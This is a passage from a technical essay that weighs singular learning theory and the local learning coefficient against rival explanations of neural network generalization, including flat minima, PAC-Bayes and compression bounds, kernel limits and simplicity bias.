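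Their formula for the memorizing solution gives at most 27,136, which would make memorizing the simpler option. But that formula treats the hidden weights as frozen, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower the 80,896. The network would have to use fewer than about 344 to bring that figure below 27,136. The measured fall in the LLC is therefore better evidence for their account than the formulas are.

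Lakkapragada tested whether changes in free energy predict how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on the same addition task, 168 grokked. The relationship had the expected sign, but the fit was poor. A similar test on toy models of superposition was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions. These results count only weakly against singular learning theory, since Lakkapragada borrowed the formula for the waiting time from chemistry. A footnote reports that, on a task of fitting sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower LLC than a compact model that generalized. Lakkapragada gives no figures for this result, but if it holds, it is a bigger problem for the theory, because it means the LLC cannot rank models of different designs by how well they generalize.

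### A bound that does not require Bayesian learning

Lau and colleagues expect the learning coefficient to be useful outside Bayesian learning, but they write that "whether the connection with generalization will continue to hold is unknown". Muta and Imaizumi have since proved a connection for a special case. Let w₀ be a global minimum of the expected loss. Then for some distance δ, with high probability, all weights w within δ of w₀ satisfy

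test loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λ(w₀)·L·B/n) + C·δ² + η

Here B is the largest loss in the neighborhood, L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, C is a constant, and η sets the level of confidence. The result holds for any training method, including SGD, that ends up in the neighborhood. It also requires a realizable truth and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

The bound is far too loose to explain the performance of real networks. If L and B are equal, the square-root term exceeds the largest possible loss until n is more than 18,432 times λ. With CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, λ would have to be below 2.7 for the term to fall below that loss. The term C·δ² also does not shrink as the amount of data grows.

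The proof also does not depend on the learning coefficient. Muta and Imaizumi first derive their limit on complexity using the rank of the Hessian, then replace the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. Keeping the rank would give an equal or tighter bound, so the theorem does not show that the finer structure of singularities improves generalization. They also compared the Hessian's eigenvalues with LLC estimates in small networks. For a smooth activation function, 2λ was a rough upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues, but they say that the ReLU results "do not clearly support" the claim.

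### Finite data in high dimensions

Even a truly Bayesian network might not follow the theory at realistic sample sizes. In the online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes exact if the network stays fixed while the data grow. But he argues that for a network with many parameters, the formula's error on finite data could be very large. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with some power of the parameter count. Vaintrob concedes that such cases often don't arise in practice, so the objection depends on examples of networks where the error is large.

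The addition task is far from the limit, with only 2,809 pairs of numbers modulo 53, while Cullen and colleagues' formula gives a λ of 80,896. The approximation needs n to be large compared with λ, so it cannot be reliable here. For the same task, Vaintrob cites an analysis in which the free energy comes from a typical distribution of weights across many neurons rather than from any one singularity. In that analysis, each neuron contributes a fixed amount to leading order, so Cullen and colleagues' finding that the LLC grows in proportion to width fits this account as well as their own.

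Vaintrob's second example is a linear network that learns to factor a matrix into two smaller ones. Singular learning theory gives a low λ if many of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero. In trained networks, the i-th singular value is often roughly i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so the values shrink gradually, with no clear gap between large and small. Leaving out a singular value s adds about s²/2 to the loss per example, so fitting it becomes worthwhile once n·s² is large enough. If α = 0.5, doubling the data roughly doubles the number of singular values worth fitting. The effective complexity then keeps rising with n, and no single λ describes it. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

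The best evidence for the theory comes from Lau and colleagues' linear networks, where estimates matched the theory with 100 million parameters and only a million examples. So having far more parameters than examples does not by itself make the theory fail. But those networks learned targets generated by a network of the same design, often with singular values of exactly zero. The labels also contained almost no noise, which makes it easier to separate small singular values from zero. Vaintrob expects the theory to work under these favorable conditions.

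Vaintrob regards many of the experiments with LLC estimates as valuable but objects to explaining them by singularities. The estimator measures how the loss responds to noise of a particular strength. Physicists would call this quantity a heat capacity, and it is meaningful whether or not the network is near a singularity. One way to test the explanation is to vary n or β over a wide range. Near a singularity that dominates the free energy, the estimate should level off at a fixed λ, but Vaintrob says that it does not in the cases of interest.

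## Does the argument explain generalization better than its rivals?

Singular learning theory is one of several explanations of why large networks generalize. Unlike the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, the LLC describes a single set of trained weights and depends on the data, so it can differ between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels. Flatness measures, PAC-Bayes bounds, kernel theories and theories of simplicity bias share this advantage, so they are closer rivals.

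### Flat minima

Many researchers link generalization to flat minima, where the loss changes little when the weights change. They usually measure flatness with the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network changes the simplest measures, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) mentions a newer measure that rescaling doesn't affect, so the rescaling problem does not rule out flatness in general.

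Murfet and colleagues raise a deeper objection. One older measure takes the volume of weights with error below a tolerance t and divides it by t^(d/2), which is how the volume would scale if K were quadratic in all d directions. If K is quadratic in only d′ directions, with coefficients c₁ to c_d′, the negative logarithm of this ratio is, up to a constant,

½(d − d′)·log t + ½·Σ log cᵢ

In a regular model, d′ = d, so the first term vanishes and only the curvatures matter. In a singular model, the answer depends on an arbitrary tolerance t. As t shrinks, the number of flat directions matters more and the curvatures matter less, which is why one measures λ instead.

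Another option is to count the steep directions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Andrew Gordon Wilson, 2025) uses the effective dimensionality, Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α), where the hᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues and α is a cutoff. A direction with curvature far above α counts as almost one, and one with curvature far below α counts as almost zero.

If the loss is exactly quadratic near the trained weights and the sampler works perfectly, the LLC estimate is half the effective dimensionality with α = γ/(nβ), where γ is the strength of the pull toward the trained weights. Each direction with curvature h adds ½·h/(h + γ/(nβ)) to the estimate. Apart from the factor of one half, the two measures differ only where the loss is not quadratic.

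Muta and Imaizumi give an example in which higher-order terms matter. A linear network with 26 parameters learns a map of rank one from three inputs to ten outputs through two hidden units. Two of the weight settings that compute this map have an LLC of 7, but the Hessian has rank 14 at the first and 12 at the second. Half the rank matches the LLC at the first setting but is only 6 at the second, where the Hessian misses a contribution from terms above second order. In theory λ is the better count, but its advantage may be small in large networks, since short sampling runs mostly detect steep directions.

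### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, argues that deep learning never needed a new theory of generalization. On this view, a model can generalize however flexible it is, as long as it prefers simple solutions, and decades-old bounds already explain why.

The simplest of these bounds gives each possible trained network a prior probability P before anyone sees the data. For any error rate between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

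test error ≤ training error + √((log 1/P + log 1/δ)/(2n))

If P is higher for networks with shorter descriptions, log 1/P is roughly log 2 times the number of bits in the compressed network. The bound then depends on the compressed size rather than the number of parameters. It holds for any training method and any n, and it doesn't require the truth to be realizable or the loss to be analytic.

It also passes the random-label test. Memorizing 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the square root larger than 1 and the bound useless, as it should be. A network trained on real labels may compress much further, but to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence, a description of the whole network must fit into about 180 bytes. PAC-Bayes bounds relax this requirement by considering a distribution Q over networks, so that the Kullback-Leibler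 divergence of Q from the prior replaces log 1/P. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of parameters. Muta and Imaizumi's bound, by contrast, is useless at that scale unless λ is very small.

PAC-Bayes and singular learning theory overlap. For the Bayesian posterior, the average training loss times the number of training examples n, plus the posterior's divergence from the prior, equals the free energy. Watanabe's λ·log n is therefore the leading value of the PAC-Bayes complexity term when n is large. Compression theory also overlaps with singular learning theory. Its classical form, minimum description length, assumes a regular model, but Urdshals and colleagues extended it to singular models.

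Lau and colleagues point out that their LLC estimator also resembles a common PAC-Bayes measure of flatness. That measure adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight, which raises the training loss by about ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The LLC estimator instead samples from the posterior near the trained weights, whatever its shape. This is more accurate, but a PAC-Bayes bound holds for any distribution over the weights that meets its conditions, so a Gaussian that matches the posterior badly loosens the bound without invalidating it.

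Wilson's own examples also weaken the claim that singularities are necessary. One is a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with their order. It fits simple data with a simple curve, yet it can also fit pure noise perfectly. With well-spread inputs, this model is regular, and λ is 75.5 whatever the true curve is. It generalizes because the penalty acts as a prior that favors low orders. In Watanabe's formula, the prior affects only the terms that stay bounded as n grows, so λ does not reflect this effect. Murfet and Wei's group made their claim about neural networks, but an overparameterized model can evidently generalize without singularities, so they would have to show that a network's prior or training could not have the same effect.

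The bounds in Wilson's account show that a compressible network with low training error will generalize, but they don't explain why training produces compressible networks. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to a smaller size after training than smaller ones do, and calls the reason an open question. Degeneracy is one possible explanation, because weights that barely affect the loss can be specified with few bits.

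### Very wide networks

Kernel theories study networks with infinitely wide layers. With random weights, the output of such a network follows a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions determined by a kernel that measures how similar two inputs are. In a related limit, training by gradient descent becomes regression with a fixed kernel, and this regression has an exact solution for any amount of data.

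Wilson reports that a Gaussian process reproduces the random-label results on CIFAR10. It fits the training images perfectly even when some labels are wrong, and its accuracy on new images falls steadily as the number of wrong labels rises. The marginal likelihood also falls, for both the Gaussian process and a ResNet, which supports using free energy as a score. But the Gaussian process result also shows that the puzzle arises in a model with infinitely many parameters. There, the result comes from the kernel, which gives some functions more prior weight than others, and λ plays no part.

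Kernel theories are simple, but they leave out representation learning, because the hidden features barely change during training in the kernel limit. Wilson lists representation learning among the ways in which neural networks really do differ from other models. Singular learning theory covers networks of finite width, whose features do change.

### Simplicity bias

Another group of theories starts with the map from weights to functions. If someone picks a network's weights at random, some functions come up far more often than others. Joar Skalse, who had worked on this approach, writes in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that a function's probability is roughly 2^(−C), where C is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Skalse adds that SGD behaves approximately like a random choice among the weights that fit the training data. If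 so, a trained network would usually compute a simple function. Wilson cites a supporting experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained by SGD.

This explanation is also about volume, but it concerns the total volume of weights that compute a function, not the scaling exponent λ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume around a trained network directly, partly to compare networks that generalize well with those that do not. In a comment on Skalse's post, Murfet stresses that the size of a region affects the free energy only through a term that does not grow with the number of samples, n. With enough data λ matters more than the volume, but realistic amounts may not be enough.

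Simplicity bias does not fully explain generalization either. Another commenter shows that any map with a short description must give complex functions low probability. Ordinary polynomial fitting meets this condition but often generalizes badly. So neural networks must also give high probability to many useful simple functions, and the general argument doesn't explain why they do.

### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

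Skalse's main objection is that a function with a low λ need not be simple. Watanabe's theorems hold for any parameterization that meets their conditions, including one chosen so that complicated functions have the lowest λ. Such a model would favor complicated functions and generalize badly from small datasets. Skalse therefore concludes that the theory needs additional facts about neural networks to explain why they find functions that generalize.

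The example in the post is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃·x + θ₄θ₅θ₆·x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀·x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅·x⁴

The only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it. Skalse says x⁴ has the lower λ because more changes to the parameters leave it unaltered, and that this biases the model toward a needlessly complicated answer.

A direct calculation contradicts this. Suppose first that the inputs take at least five different values, so that the data determine every coefficient. K then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a parameter, so their contributions to λ add up:

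- If a coefficient's true value is not zero, the parameters with the right product form a smooth surface. K is quadratic in the one direction that leaves the surface, which contributes 1/2.
- If the true value is zero, the squared error is a product of squared parameters. The largest exponent is 2, which again contributes 1/2.

The total is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can express, including the constant and x⁴. An ordinary quartic with five parameters has the same total. The set of parameters that compute a given function always has ten dimensions. Only the multiplicity m differs, at 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the term −(m − 1)·log log n slightly favors the constant.

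With Skalse's single data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes this sum at the same rate, so λ is 1/2 for every function that fits, and the example fails on either reading. Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory, made the related point in the comments that this polynomial's symmetries are much the same everywhere in parameter space, while neural networks have extra symmetries at particular weights.

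The objection survives the failure of the example. Murfet did not work out which function had the lower λ, but accepted that one could build a model of the kind Skalse wanted. Lau, Wei and their co-authors later did so, in an appendix written partly in response to Skalse. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. Near w = 1, the error relative to f₁ is proportional to 1 − w, so K is quadratic and λ = 1/2. Near w = 0, the error relative to f₂ is proportional to w⁸, so K grows as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The complicated function therefore has a much lower λ. If w is uniformly distributed, f₂ makes up at least 99% of the mixture for 56% of the values of w, while f₁ does so for only 0.13%.

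Lau and colleagues conclude that the LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular model to implement, not how simple the function itself is. They agree with Skalse that it would be "tautological" to explain the simplicity bias of neural networks by a bias toward low LLC, a significant concession because it comes from Wei's own group. But they also find their example contrived. A network's weights seem to them more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two fixed functions, so they conjecture that the LLC of a neural network might still track simplicity in a more general sense.

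Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's statement that the theory abstracts away from the map from parameters to functions. He pointed out that λ depends on that map, together with the true distribution and the prior. This is correct. In the w⁸ model, for example, λ is 1/16 because the exponent is 8. But his reply doesn't answer Skalse, because nobody has shown in general that the maps of real networks give low λ to the functions people need them to learn.

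### Murfet's two questions

In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet separated two questions that people often combine. The first is how overparameterized models can generalize at all, when criteria such as the BIC suggest that they should not. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, provided that the large-data limit, the step from Bayesian learning to SGD and the condition of relatively finite variance hold in practice. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. Murfet said existing results are far from answering it, because researchers don't know what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models or what makes a dataset "natural".

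Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and agreed that the polynomial was a pathological case and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Little disagreement remained about the mathematics. Murfet's position is also more modest than the 2020 preprint's.

Murfet still sees progress on the question about neural networks. If one draws a single set of weights from the posterior, its expected loss on new data is about

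L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much sets of weights drawn from the posterior disagree about the training examples. The question then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are all small for real networks and real data. Skalse accepts that this is a meaningful reduction but expects to learn more by studying the map from weights to functions directly. Skalse and Wilson also see little mystery in how overparameterized models can generalize at all, since a Bayesian can give some prior probability to every function and more to the simple ones. If they are right, singular learning theory comes closest to answering the question that needed it least.

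### Results on monomial networks

In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that addresses what is special about neural networks. It concerns fully connected networks without biases whose activation function raises its input to a power r. At almost all weights, the matrix of derivatives of the network's function has its maximum rank. Weights where the rank is lower are called critical points.

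Suppose the network has L weight matrices and no layer after the input is wider than D. Kohn and colleagues prove that if r is greater than 9·(D(D − 1))^(L−1), the critical points are exactly the subnetworks. These are weights at which some hidden neuron is inactive or duplicates another, so that a smaller network computes the same function. In these networks, extra degeneracy of this kind therefore always means that fewer neurons would be enough. This rules out cases like Lau and colleagues' w⁸ model, where the most degenerate point computes a complicated function.

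Kohn and colleagues connect the theorem to λ by assuming that K is exactly quadratic, which makes λ half the rank. This assumption often fails at critical points, as it does in Muta and Imaizumi's 26-parameter network.

A short calculation supplies the missing step for networks with one hidden layer and one output, by showing that functions that need fewer neurons have a lower λ. If the true function needs fewer neurons than the network has, a spare neuron can have incoming weights close to zero, and K then grows only as the 2r-th power of their size. With k inputs, each spare neuron adds at most k/(2r) to λ, while each needed neuron adds k/2. For example, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and r = 19, the lowest power the theorem allows, a spare neuron adds at most about 0.05 and a needed one adds 1.

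This narrows the question only for an unusual class of neural networks. With three weight matrices and layers of ten neurons, r would have to exceed 72,900, and nobody trains networks with such activations. Kohn and colleagues warn that the equivalence may not hold for ReLU networks, and the critical points of attention-based networks are still unclassified. For convolutional networks with monomial activations, earlier work found critical points only at weights that compute the zero function. The image networks that made the puzzle famous are also convolutional, and if the same is true of them, critical points cannot be the reason they generalize. The theorem also involves no data, so it doesn't explain why the labels of real photographs should be close to a function that a small network can compute.
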